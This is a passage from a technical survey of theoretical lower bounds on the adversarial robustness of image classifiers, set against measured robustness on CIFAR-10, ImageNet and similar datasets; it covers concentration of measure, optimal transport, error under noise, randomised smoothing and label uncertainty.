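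Pal and colleagues give an example on a high-dimensional sphere. They pack one class into a small cap, with a density that grows without limit towards the cap's centre, and spread the other class evenly over the rest of the sphere. The unbounded density makes U infinite, so the spherical version of the impossibility theorem gives no bound, yet a flat boundary around the cap is robust.

The result does not show how to train such a classifier, and nobody has shown that photographs satisfy the separation condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check the condition for real image distributions.

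### Attacks at higher resolution

Even if geometry does not force vulnerability, trained networks might still become easier to attack as image resolution increases. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by shrinking the images in each collection to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. At each resolution they trained four architectures, each without a defence and with each of three defences, for a total of 192 networks. They then used a gradient attack to search for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's label for each correctly classified image.

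The next table gives the distortion that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90 percent of these images. The paper reports it as a mean squared error, which the table converts into a root-mean-square change per pixel value, in brightness steps of 1/255, and into an L2 length.

| Dataset | Change per value, 64 × 64 | Change per value, 400 × 400 | L2 length, 64 × 64 | L2 length, 400 × 400 |
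|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 steps | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 steps | 0.5 steps | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Attacks became much easier per pixel, with the mean squared error falling about sixfold on Food-30, fifteenfold on VegSeed and more than twentyfold on ResynthDB. The L2 length still grew because the larger images have 39 times as many values, so an attacker with a fixed L2 budget would do worse at the higher resolution.

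Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, needed on average 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared error of untargeted ones. The paper proves that this increase becomes negligible as the dimension grows, but the proof again assumes that U stays bounded, which the paper's own volume estimates contradict.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the data or the networks. An earlier theorem by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that it comes from the networks. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, and proved that the L2 distance at which every classifier must fail grows by exactly a factor of b. The unavoidable vulnerability per pixel therefore stays the same. Ordinary networks still became more vulnerable on the enlarged digits, which they attribute to weak training.

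Half of that proof applies to any photographs. A classifier can average each block of pixels before doing anything else, and averaging never increases the mean squared error of a perturbation. The best robustness per pixel at 256 × 256 is thus at least as good as at 64 × 64, provided that the smaller images are block averages. On VegSeed, the strongest 64 × 64 network withstood nine times the mean squared error that fooled the strongest 256 × 256 network. Shrinking the larger images first should recover most of that difference, at some cost in clean accuracy. (The datasets used bilinear interpolation instead of block averages, so the comparison is approximate.)

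Shafahi and colleagues suspected that their adversarially trained MNIST networks were close to the fundamental limit. The networks failed abruptly beyond a certain perturbation budget, and this budget doubled when the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the limit. But a network far from the limit would show the same doubling if it learned the same function at each resolution. They also found that CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable than networks trained on enlarged MNIST digits, even though the digit images had slightly more pixel values, and suggested that CIFAR-10 classes have a lower U. This may be true, but it can explain the difference through the bound only if U is small enough to make the bound positive.

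### Images from a smooth generator

The cube bound is weak because it measures volume in a space where almost every point looks like static. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi and colleagues avoid this by measuring probability under the data distribution itself. They assume that a generator g turns d independent standard Gaussian numbers, the latent vector, into an image. Suppose that g stretches distances by at most a factor L, and let pᵢ be the probability that the classifier gives a generated image the label i. The share of images whose label an attacker can change within distance η is then at least

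Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + η/L) − (1 − pᵢ)], where aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ).

The latent vectors that lead to any label other than i form a set of probability 1 − pᵢ. Expanding this set by η/L in the latent space adds at least the probability in brackets, and every added vector has label i but lies within η/L of a vector with another label. Summing over the labels gives the formula. The paper allows more general forms of smoothness than a single stretch factor.

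With ten equally common labels, an attacker needs a perturbation of at most 0.16L to change the label of a quarter of the images, and at most 0.36L for half of them. The error-based bound for the same generator limits the median radius only to 1.64L when the error rate is 5 percent. The bound without the error premise is stronger because it expands a set holding 90 percent of the probability instead of 5 percent.

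Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with 100 latent numbers on SVHN and CIFAR-10, estimated their smoothness, and compared the resulting limits with the robustness of trained classifiers. The table shows the size of change that is enough to alter the classifier's label for a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the average length of a latent vector or an image.

| Dataset and classifier | Clean error | Change to the latent vector | Change to another generated image | Any change to the pixels |
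|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN: limit for any classifier | – | 1.6% | 36% | 36% |
| SVHN: ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.66% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10: limit for any classifier | – | 1.6% | 10% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.30% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.36% | 0.83% | 0.20% |

In the latent space, the limit is only two to five times the measured values. For ordinary pixel perturbations, it is 26 times the measured value for the SVHN network and 50 times for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Fawzi and colleagues believe the image limits are loose because their smoothness assumption can be conservative, even though they require it to hold only with high probability, not for every pair of latent vectors. But the limit for pixel perturbations can't be much looser than the limit for generated images. From any classifier, they construct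 another that gives each input the label the original gives its nearest generated image. Any perturbation that fools the new classifier is at least half as large as the smallest generated-image perturbation that fools the original.

A CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of about 28 if its pixel values are near one half. Ten percent of that is 2.8, more than five times the benchmark budget of 0.5. If a single stretch factor produced this limit, L would be about 18, and the formula would imply that at least 5 percent of images are attackable at the benchmark budget. This is the only bound so far that gives a noticeable figure on CIFAR-10 for a classifier without errors. The best robust networks fail on about 14 percent of images at the same budget, so 5 percent would be a substantial part of their failures.

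However, the bound depends heavily on the assumption that the generator is continuous. As the latent vector moves from one that produces a cat to one that produces a dog, a continuous generator must also produce images in between. Any classifier must place a boundary somewhere among these intermediate images, and the bound includes the images near that boundary. The true label may be unclear or may itself change among such images, and a real dataset may contain very few of them.

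Fawzi and colleagues allow for this by defining smoothness so that the generator can jump, for example when each class has its own generating function. If the permitted jump is larger than the attacker's budget, the bound is zero. They also argue in reverse that if human vision is robust to small perturbations, then no very smooth generator with very many latent dimensions can describe natural images.

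A further theorem covers generators that only approximate the real distribution. It adds δ to the limit, where δ is the average distance generated images would have to move to match real ones. At a budget of 0.5, the theorem is informative only if δ is below 0.5. For 32 × 32 colour images, a δ of 0.5 is an average mismatch of about two brightness steps per pixel value, so this is a very demanding standard for a generator.

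### Pairing images from different classes

Optimal-transport bounds use the distances between classes and need neither a density limit nor a generator. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, considered two equally common classes. If an image of one class lies within 2ε of an image of the other, an attacker who can move each image by up to ε can move both to their midpoint. A classifier must give the midpoint a single label, so it misclassifies at least one of the two.

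The bound comes from pairing as many such images as possible, using each image only once. If a share m of each class can be paired, every classifier has a robust error of at least m/2. Optimal transport extends this from finite samples to continuous distributions. If T is the smallest share of probability that must move farther than 2ε to turn one class's distribution into the other's, the lowest possible robust error in this setting is (1 − T)/2, and some classifier attains it.

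On a finite set of images, the bound is zero until 2ε reaches the distance between the two closest images of opposite classes. At an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a nonzero bound requires two such images within a distance of 1, an average difference of less than five brightness steps per pixel value. A photograph of a cat and one of a horse are almost never that similar. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the two images could differ by at most 16 steps at any pixel value.

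Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, using 2,000 training images from each class. Under L∞, they found the classes "very well separated", which made the bounds uninteresting. Under L2, adversarially trained networks had higher error than the bound, and the gap widened as the budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10. Training stopped converging beyond a budget of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Although training failed at the smallest budget on CIFAR-10, the bound needed a much larger budget there than on the other two datasets to reach 50 percent, where no classifier can beat guessing. By this measure, CIFAR-10's classes are the furthest apart.

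A bound computed from a sample tends to be too low. Two thousand images per class are sparse in 3,072 dimensions, and a larger sample would contain closer pairs. A value of zero therefore shows that some classifier could be robust on those images, but not that one could be robust on all photographs of cats and horses. The half-space measurements avoided this problem by using simple sets and held-out images.

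For two Gaussian classes that differ only in their centres, no sampling is necessary. If both have standard deviation σ in every direction and the best possible classifier has clean error α₀, then by the theorem of Bhagoji and colleagues the lowest possible robust error under L2 perturbations of size ε is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α₀) + ε/σ), provided ε is at most half the distance between the centres. This is the Gaussian floor evaluated at α₀, the error that the overlap of the classes makes unavoidable. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) extends the approach with further formulas for the best error under attack and with explicit bounds that use the high-dimensional geometry of each class.

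The bound depends strongly on the distance between the centres. With σ = 0.25 and an L2 budget of 0.5, every classifier has a robust error of at least 2.3 percent when the centres are 2 apart, but this minimum falls to about one in a billion when they are 4 apart.

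## Applying the bounds to errors under random noise

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer, Carlini and Cubuk studied noisy copies of a single image, which avoids having to know the distribution of natural images. The bound is stronger in this setting because the noisy copies have a Gaussian distribution by construction and because classifiers often make far more mistakes on noisy images than on clean ones.

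### The bound for noisy copies

Suppose we make noisy copies of a correctly classified image x₀ by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The copies spread equally in all directions around x₀, so their effective scale under L2 is exactly σ. With σ = 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, the scale is 1/79 of the 7.9 estimated for CIFAR-10 photographs. We assume the noise doesn't change what the image shows, so every copy keeps x₀'s true label.

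Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong (the letter stood for the input distribution in earlier sections). By the Gaussian inequality, the share of copies within L2 distance ε of an error is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

The median noisy copy therefore lies within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

| Share of copies misclassified (σ = 0.1) | Upper limit on the median distance to an error | Copies within 0.5 of an error, at least |
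|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 99.99% |
| 1% | 0.23 | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 97% |
| 0.01% | 0.37 | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | 60% |

The median distance could exceed the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 only if μ were below Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. Confirming a rate that low for one image would require classifying about 10 million noisy copies of it without a mistake.

Real networks are nowhere near it. Ford and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.15. It reached 99.9 percent accuracy on the noisy training images but only 77.5 percent on noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, test accuracy was 62.2 percent.

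These averages can't be used directly in the formula, which applies to one image at a time. A network with 22.5 percent average error might misclassify every noisy copy of some images and no copies of the others, and the bound would then imply nothing about the others, so we need to know how the errors are distributed over images. For a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images had an error rate in noise of at least 0.1 percent. According to the table, at least 97 percent of the noisy copies of each of those images lie within 0.5 of an error. An attacker with the benchmark L2 budget can therefore make the network misclassify at least 39 percent of noisy test images. No bound for clean CIFAR-10 images comes close to that figure at the same budget.

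### From noisy copies back to the clean image

Benchmarks attack the clean image x₀, which the theorem does not cover. If the error set is a half-space, the clean image is as far from the boundary as the median noisy copy, at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ), because noise moves a copy towards the flat boundary as often as away from it. With a 1 percent error rate at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore 0.23 from the clean image, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the clean one.

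For other shapes the step can fail completely. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of the clean image x₀ and wrong everywhere beyond. Nearly all noisy copies lie about 5.54 from x₀, and about 1 percent lie beyond 5.71. The median copy is about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one. Conversely, a tiny ball of errors right beside the clean image would contain almost none of the noisy copies, so no realistic noise test would reveal it.

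Even a slight bend in the boundary matters, because noise moves the image in thousands of directions at once. Together, the bends along the 3,071 directions parallel to the boundary shift the boundary that the noisy copies encounter by about ½ × σ² × 3,071 × the mean curvature. At σ = 0.1 this is about 15 times the mean curvature, so a mean curvature of 0.015 would shift the boundary by 0.23, as much as the predicted distance. The true distance could then be about 0.47 or almost zero, depending on which way the boundary bends. A curve with that curvature would look straight in any two-dimensional picture, because its radius is 66, more than the diagonal of the cube that contains all CIFAR-10 images.

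Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already proved that if the boundary is flat enough, the distance to it in a random direction is of the order of √n times the shortest distance, where n is the number of pixel values. They measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that touches the boundary and fits on one side of it, taken at the worst point. For an error 0.23 away in 3,072 dimensions, the theorem applies only if this radius is at least 3,500. A boundary can fail this very strict requirement and still behave as if it were flat, because bends towards the image and away from it cancel under noise. They report that their estimates were accurate for trained networks, so the formula seems to hold more widely than they proved.

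### What Ford and colleagues measured

The 2019 experiments used five networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 images: the ordinary and adversarially trained networks released by Madry and colleagues, and one trained on noisy images with σ up to 0.4. The other two were Inception v3 networks for ImageNet, one trained on clean images and one on noisy ones.

For each test image, the group found the noise level σ at which the classifier misclassified 1 percent of noisy copies. They then searched for the error nearest to the clean image using projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. If the decision boundary were flat, this error would be 2.33σ from the clean image. For most images, the distance was close to this prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than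 predicted.

Three individual images show the size of the discrepancies. The predictions here follow from the published error rates.

| Network and image | σ | Copies with a wrong label | Half-space prediction | Nearest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, wrongly labelled "frog" | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet panda, wrongly labelled "miniature poodle" | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.19 |

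(For the second image, the paper prints a prediction of 0.081, which would fit an error rate of 2.1 percent.) The panda also shows that it matters which errors one counts. An attack that could choose any wrong label found an error of a different class, "indri", at a distance of only 0.024. With a flat boundary that close, 38 percent of the noisy copies would be classified as indris, so the rate for poodles alone poorly estimates the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

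In a second experiment, Ford and colleagues tested the theorem on the noisy copies themselves by attacking 1,000 copies of each test image and recording the median distance to an error. For all five networks, the medians were close to the greatest distance the theorem allows at the observed error rates. The attack may miss the nearest error, so the true medians may be lower and the networks may be further from the optimum than they appear in the plots.

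Still, the error rate in noise predicts the distance to an error fairly well, unlike the error rate on clean photographs, which explains little about attacks. But this leaves open why networks make so many mistakes in noise.

If a network's errors in noise and under attack come from the same boundary, moving that boundary farther from the inputs should reduce both. Adversarial training reduced both on CIFAR-10. It raised accuracy under shot noise, which imitates the graininess of dim photographs, from 59.3 to 82.8 percent, averaged over five strengths. Training on Gaussian noise with σ up to 0.1 raised it to 91.8 percent. The group also tested several published ImageNet defences that stronger attacks had since broken, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. They proposed measuring test error in noise as an easy check on new defences.

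MNIST was the exception. Madry and colleagues' robust network, which withstands L∞ perturbations of 0.3 on most digits, was only 78.2 percent accurate in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, while an ordinary network was 96.9 percent accurate. The robust network seems to first compare each pixel with a threshold, which removes any change too small to cross it. With a threshold of 0.5, a black pixel shifted by 0.3 stays below the threshold, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 would push about 5 percent of black pixels over it. The decision boundary of such a network is far from flat, so a defence can fail the noise check by misclassifying many noisy digits and still protect clean digits against small perturbations.

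### Evidence from newer networks

These tests are seven years old, and nobody appears to have repeated the comparison of distances on networks from 2025 or 2026. Two recent papers are relevant to parts of it.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, searched around 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images for perpendicular directions in which the boundary is close. Along up to 50 such directions, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly. This rules out both isolated pockets of error and a single half-space of error. If the boundary were flat, any direction perpendicular to the shortest path would run parallel to it and never reach it.

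The half-space formula stays surprisingly accurate despite this, because the distance changes slowly with the error rate. Suppose 50 flat boundaries, perpendicular to one another and equally far from the clean image, together produce an error rate of 1 percent. Each lies 3.54σ from the clean image, compared with 2.33σ for a single boundary, but the median noisy copy is only about 1.34σ from an error. In the 2019 measurements, both distances were near 2.33σ, which suggests that one or a few boundaries usually account for most of the errors.

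Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature. Near clean images, the boundaries of ordinary networks tended to bend away from the image, so the errors formed a bulge toward it. By the curvature calculation above, this should put the nearest error closer to the image than a noise test predicts. Adversarial training made the boundaries flatter.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 finding that the adversarially trained network departed most from the half-space prediction. A possible explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is that the network's boundary consists of several nearly flat pieces. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training usually increased the number of different classes near an image. If nine perpendicular boundaries, one for each wrong class, shared the 1 percent error rate equally, each would lie 3.06σ from the image, about a third farther than a single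 boundary with the same total error rate.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods by their accuracy under noise and under attack. The next table gives its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform and changes each pixel value by at most the stated amount. The two noise columns cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

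| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct in noise up to 0.03 | Correct in noise up to 0.1 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 61.7% | 0.0% |
| On uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 82.3% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 99.6% | 96.6% | 46.3% |

Adversarial training again improved accuracy in noise. Training on noise did not help against the attack, whereas Ford and colleagues had found a moderate benefit. The difference may be due to the amount of noise. Uniform noise up to 0.03 has a standard deviation of 0.017, compared with up to 0.4 in their 2019 experiments. At 0.017, a flat boundary 0.04 from an image causes errors on 1 percent of noisy copies, and one 0.1 away causes almost none, so training on such weak noise does little to push the boundary farther. But if the boundary depends about equally on all 3,072 pixel values, an L∞ attacker with a budget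 of 8/255 can reach it from up to 1.74 away.

### The bound is weak under L∞

All the strong results above use L2 budgets. Under L∞, the slowest-expanding error set is the one-pixel half-space of Prescott and colleagues, whose boundary an attacker can shift by only ε/σ standard deviations. At ε = 8/255 and σ = 0.1, the shift is 0.31 standard deviations, so if a classifier gets 1 percent of noisy copies wrong, the bound guarantees only that 2.2 percent are within reach of an error. It guarantees this for half of the copies only if the classifier gets at least 38 percent of them wrong without an attack.

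Error sets that depend on many pixel values expand much faster. If a flat boundary gives equal weight to k values, the attacker can shift it √k times as far as a boundary that depends on only one. With k = 55, fewer than 2 percent of the values in a CIFAR-10 image, a 1 percent error rate grows to 50 percent. With all 3,072 values, it grows to practically 100 percent. Trained networks presumably use many pixels, which would explain why L∞ attacks on them work so well, but the theorem does not guarantee this larger expansion.

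Weaker noise makes ε/σ larger and so strengthens the bound for a given error rate. At σ = 0.01, an error rate of only 0.09 percent puts the median noisy copy within 8/255 of an error. But networks make few mistakes under such weak noise, except on images near the decision boundary.

The cube bound of Shafahi and colleagues implies few adversarial errors at the noise error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured. For their ordinary ResNet-18 in uniform noise up to 0.03, about 5 percent of correctly classified images have more than 10 percent of their noisy copies misclassified. Another 1.6 percent of images have between 5 and 10 percent misclassified, and a further 3.7 percent have between 1 and 5 percent. The noise fills a cube of side 0.06, so the bound applies with an effective scale of 0.024. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, it implies robust errors of at least 51, 37 and 15 percent on the copies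 in these three groups. Across all correctly classified images, this adds up to 3.7 percent of noisy copies, compared with 2.4 percent misclassified without an attack. AutoAttack fooled the same network on every clean image.

Under L2, by contrast, a budget of 0.5 is 21 times the effective scale, so nearly every copy in the three groups lies within reach of an error, and the floor is about 10 percent.

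### The same calculation as a guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses this mathematics as a defence. It builds a new classifier from an existing one by classifying many noisy copies of an image and returning the most common label. Suppose that a share μ of the copies, less than half, receives some other label. If an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance of ε, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by the same amount. Among all sets that hold a share μ of the original distribution, the set whose share grows most is a half-space, and its share becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ). The majority label therefore can't change until ε reaches −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

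The same distance appears in the bound, where it is the farthest that the median noisy copy can be from an error of the original classifier. Here it is a radius around the clean image within which no attack on the smoothed classifier can succeed. With σ = 0.1 and 1 percent of copies outvoted, most copies are within 0.23 of an error of the original classifier, yet the smoothed classifier is provably stable up to 0.23 from the clean image. Errors close to noisy copies therefore don't rule out a robust classifier for the clean images.

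The guarantee is harder to obtain at larger distances. To certify a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.1, all but 3 in 10 million noisy copies would have to agree. With σ = 0.25, 97.7 percent agreement is enough, but noise that strong makes many images hard to classify, even for a network trained on it.

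## Why trained classifiers do far worse than the bounds require

On CIFAR-10 at L∞ 8/255, concentration forces at most one or two percentage points of extra error, yet the best robust networks lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy under attack. The bound is low because it is a minimum over all error sets of a given size, including sets that no training method would produce.

### Two Gaussian clusters

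Zhang and Evans's example of two Gaussian clusters, from *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, shows how such a set arises. Inputs come in equal numbers from the two clusters, each with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the true label says which centre is nearer. Suppose an error set holds a share α₁ of one cluster and α₂ of the other, so that the error rate is α = (α₁ + α₂)/2. Applying the Gaussian inequality to each cluster shows that an L2 attacker with budget ε achieves a robust error of at least

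½Φ(Φ⁻¹(α₁) + ε/σ) + ½Φ(Φ⁻¹(α₂) + ε/σ).

For a fixed α, this sum is smallest when the errors are split as unequally as possible between the two clusters. The best error set is therefore a half-space at the end of one cluster farthest from the other.

With σ = 0.25, centres 2 apart and a budget of 0.5, a far tail holding 1 percent of all inputs expands to 24 percent. No sensible classifier would misclassify that tail, because every input in and around it has the same label. The floor doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't reflect this.

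The example shows that the optimal error set is artificial, but it doesn't explain a large gap. Suppose a classifier puts its boundary in the wrong place, 0.49 too close to one centre, so that it errs on the 1 percent of inputs between the true boundary and its own. Those errors lie exactly where the classes meet, and they expand to 25 percent, hardly more than the far tail. (With the centres only 1 apart, the figures are 54 and 24 percent, but the attacker can then change the true label of half the inputs as well.)

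A large gap appears once the clusters also have a wide direction that carries no information about the class. Suppose overall brightness varies with a standard deviation of 7.9, the effective scale estimated earlier for CIFAR-10, while the classes still differ only along a narrow direction. A classifier that errs on the darkest 1 percent of inputs then has a robust error of 1.2 percent. The classifier with the misplaced boundary still has a robust error of 25 percent, because its errors don't depend on brightness.

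Something similar probably happens with photographs. Brightness does little to distinguish cats from dogs, so a useful classifier has to rely on features that vary less. The robust network of Wu and colleagues misclassifies 3.0 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images and 13.9 percent under L2 attacks of size 0.5. A half-space would grow that fast if images had a standard deviation of 0.63 perpendicular to its boundary, a twelfth of the scale for the whole dataset. If this account is right, the perturbations that fool such networks should lie mostly in directions in which photographs vary little.

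### Restricting the errors to ambiguous images

Zhang and Evans wanted a limit for classifiers that training could plausibly produce. They couldn't define that class directly, so they required the error set to contain images that people find hard to label.

They define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share of people choosing the assigned label) + (largest share choosing any other label).

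If 90 percent of people call an image a cat, 8 percent call it a dog and the assigned label is "cat", the image's uncertainty is 0.18. A score of 0 means everyone agrees with the assigned label, 1 means another label is as popular as the assigned one, and 2 means everyone prefers the same other label. The uncertainty of a set is the average over its images.

The human judgements come from CIFAR-10H, a dataset by Peterson and colleagues that records how people's answers were distributed for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80 percent of the images score below 0.1, and about 2 percent score above 0.7. (The paper also counts some 400 images above 1.2, which is inconsistent, since 2 percent of the test set is only 200 images.)

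Trained networks err more often on ambiguous images. For the robust networks then on RobustBench, the average uncertainty of the misclassified images was between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. This average was higher for more accurate networks. Zhang and Evans therefore looked for the error set that expands least among those with probability at least α and an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. The uncertainty requirement is mild, since an image meets it if 8.5 percent of people choose a second label and everyone else chooses the assigned one.

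Their search builds the error set from a few balls for L2 or hypercubes for L∞. At each step it tries every image in the sample as a centre, with a range of sizes, and discards any candidate whose images average less than 0.17. It keeps the remaining candidate whose expansion adds the fewest new images. Requiring every candidate to average at least 0.17 is stricter than the definition, which allows a ball with a lower average if the other balls bring the whole set up to 0.17.

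### The limit at 8 percent error

For classifiers that err on at least 8 percent of clean images, Zhang and Evans report these figures at L∞ 8/255:

| | Robust accuracy | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit, ignoring labels | 90% | 10% |
| Estimated limit, uncertainty at least 0.17 | 82% | 18% |
| Best network at the time, about 8% clean error | 66% | 34% |

The constrained error set grows by 10 points, while concentration alone can explain only 2, so by this estimate ambiguous images could account for much more of the adversarial error than concentration does. Zhang and Evans conclude that uncertain inputs may be a more fundamental cause of vulnerability than concentration.

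Wu and colleagues have since raised robust accuracy to 75.0 percent with a network that errs on 4.2 percent of clean images. The limit of 82 percent doesn't apply to this network, because it covers only classifiers that err on at least 8 percent. At an error rate of about 5 percent, the constrained search gives a limit of 91 percent, so the gap between the best network and the matching estimate is still about 16 points.

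### Does the constraint explain the drop?

Like the earlier searches, Zhang and Evans's search gives only a lower bound on the robustness limit. Apart from sampling error, the true limit is at least 82 percent and may be well above it, although they describe 82 percent as the most robustness one can hope for at that error rate. Nobody has proved that a classifier whose errors fall on ambiguous images must fail on 18 percent of images, or even on 10 percent.

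The search is also likely to miss the best set. It applies the constraint to each ball separately and does not include half-spaces, which expand more slowly on CIFAR-10 than any other shape tested under L∞. The 90 percent figure without labels matches the result for half-spaces, since an error set of 8 percent expands to about 9.5 percent at the L∞ scale of 0.34. The drop from 90 to 82 percent therefore seems to come from changing both the constraint and the shape.

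The paper allows a fair comparison at an error rate of about 5 percent, because it reports the same search with and without the constraint. Each entry gives the percentage of held-out images in the error set, then the percentage in its expansion, both averaged over five random splits.

| Budget | No constraint | Uncertainty at least 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ 4/255 | 4.50 → 6.14 | 5.06 → 7.39 |
| L∞ 8/255 | 4.76 → 7.64 | 4.85 → 9.02 |
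| L∞ 16/255 | 5.30 → 12.11 | 4.79 → 16.17 |
| L2 0.5 | 5.41 → 6.49 | 5.36 → 8.30 |
| L2 1.0 | 6.00 → 7.78 | 5.32 → 12.25 |
| L2 1.5 | 5.67 → 8.18 | 5.69 → 17.13 |

At 8/255, expanding the hypercubes adds 2.9 points without the label constraint and 4.2 with it, while expanding the best half-space adds 1.1. So of the 3.1 points between the constrained hypercubes and the half-space, 1.8 come from the change of shape and 1.3 from the labels. The constrained result varied between splits with a standard deviation of about one point, which is nearly as large as the effect of the labels.

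The effect is much clearer at large L2 budgets. At a budget of 1.5, the constraint more than doubles the size of the expanded set, which is unlikely to be noise. Ambiguous images seem to lie in more crowded parts of the dataset, at least when the search must enclose them in balls.

The constrained limit on robustness falls from 91 to 82 percent as clean error rises from 5 to 8 percent, which is an oddly large drop. The search may run out of compact groups of ambiguous images, or it may work poorly on larger sets. A constrained search over half-spaces would help to decide between these explanations, but Zhang and Evans didn't run one.

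Their convergence theorem offers little reassurance. It allows for errors in the human judgements, but if the recorded and true label distributions differ by δ (summed over the ten labels and averaged over all images), the threshold is uncertain by δ/α. At α = 0.05, a δ of 0.0085 makes the threshold uncertain by 0.17, which is the whole constraint. Label shares estimated from a limited number of people could easily have a δ that large.

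Another weakness is that the constraint describes today's networks. It would not apply to a future classifier, which might make fewer mistakes on ambiguous images and more on clear ones. Uncertainty rises with accuracy, which makes this less likely, but part of that rise may come from wrong labels. If an image of a dog is labeled "cat", a perfect classifier is marked wrong on it, and that error has high uncertainty.

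An experiment with abstention measures the effect of ambiguous images more directly. Zhang and Evans let a robust network by Carmon and colleagues skip the 2 percent of test images with the highest uncertainty. Its clean accuracy rose from 89.7 to 90.3 percent, and its robust accuracy from 59.5 to 60.4 percent. By these figures, the network misclassified about 80 of the 200 skipped images without an attack and about 170 under attack. Ambiguous images are thus far more vulnerable than average, but the skipped images accounted for only 4 percent of the network's 4,050 failures under attack.

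At least half of the failures under attack involved images with an uncertainty below 0.1, because fewer than 2,000 test images have a higher uncertainty. This is compatible with the theory, in which a clear image fails because the attacker can turn it into an ambiguous input that the classifier gets wrong. But the explanation then depends on how far errors spread from ambiguous images to clear ones, and the search can't give a lower bound on that.

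### What a vacuous bound rules out

Researchers draw different conclusions from the low floor on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Evans summarise the earlier measurements as showing that concentration of measure can account for only a small part of the vulnerability of existing image classifiers. Some function with the same error rate as these classifiers is almost fully robust, so the error rate and the distribution of images alone don't make the observed failures unavoidable.

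Comparisons between trained networks support this conclusion. RobustBench lists networks with nearly the same clean error whose error under attack ranges from 26 to almost 100 percent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found similar variation between networks on a single image distribution, their 64 × 64 images of vegetable seeds. The perturbation needed to fool a network on 90 percent of the images it classified correctly was about 20 times longer for an adversarially trained EfficientNet than for an undefended network built on CLIP, a pretrained image encoder.

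Zhang and Evans favour the other conclusion, that the measurements rule out only the version of the argument that ignores labels. The lowest robust error among trainable classifiers may be much higher than the floor. Errors and vulnerability might then be closely linked for every trainable classifier, even though they are not linked for functions in general. The experiments with concentric spheres and with noisy images show that such a link can exist, since in both cases a trained network's error rate predicted the distance to its nearest error fairly well.

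The first conclusion is correct as a claim about the theorem, and the second does not contradict it. The second is a conjecture, and it needs a definition of "learnable" precise enough to calculate with. Label uncertainty is a substitute for such a definition, and in the fair comparison above, it raises the estimated floor at 8/255 by little more than one percentage point.

Like the ordinary floor, any limit for learnable classifiers can't exceed the error of a network that someone has already trained. At a clean error rate of 4.2 percent, the result of Wu and colleagues caps the limit at 25.0 percent, assuming that the standard attack found nearly all the adversarial examples. The true limit could be anywhere between the ordinary floor of about 5 percent and that cap. The conjecture would explain most of the gap between the floor and the trained network's error if the limit were 20 percent,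 but almost none of it if the limit were 6 percent.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider the theory inconclusive about whether adversarial examples are inevitable. Like Zhao, they suspect that high-dimensional geometry alone does not explain them.

### Concentration in the network instead of the data

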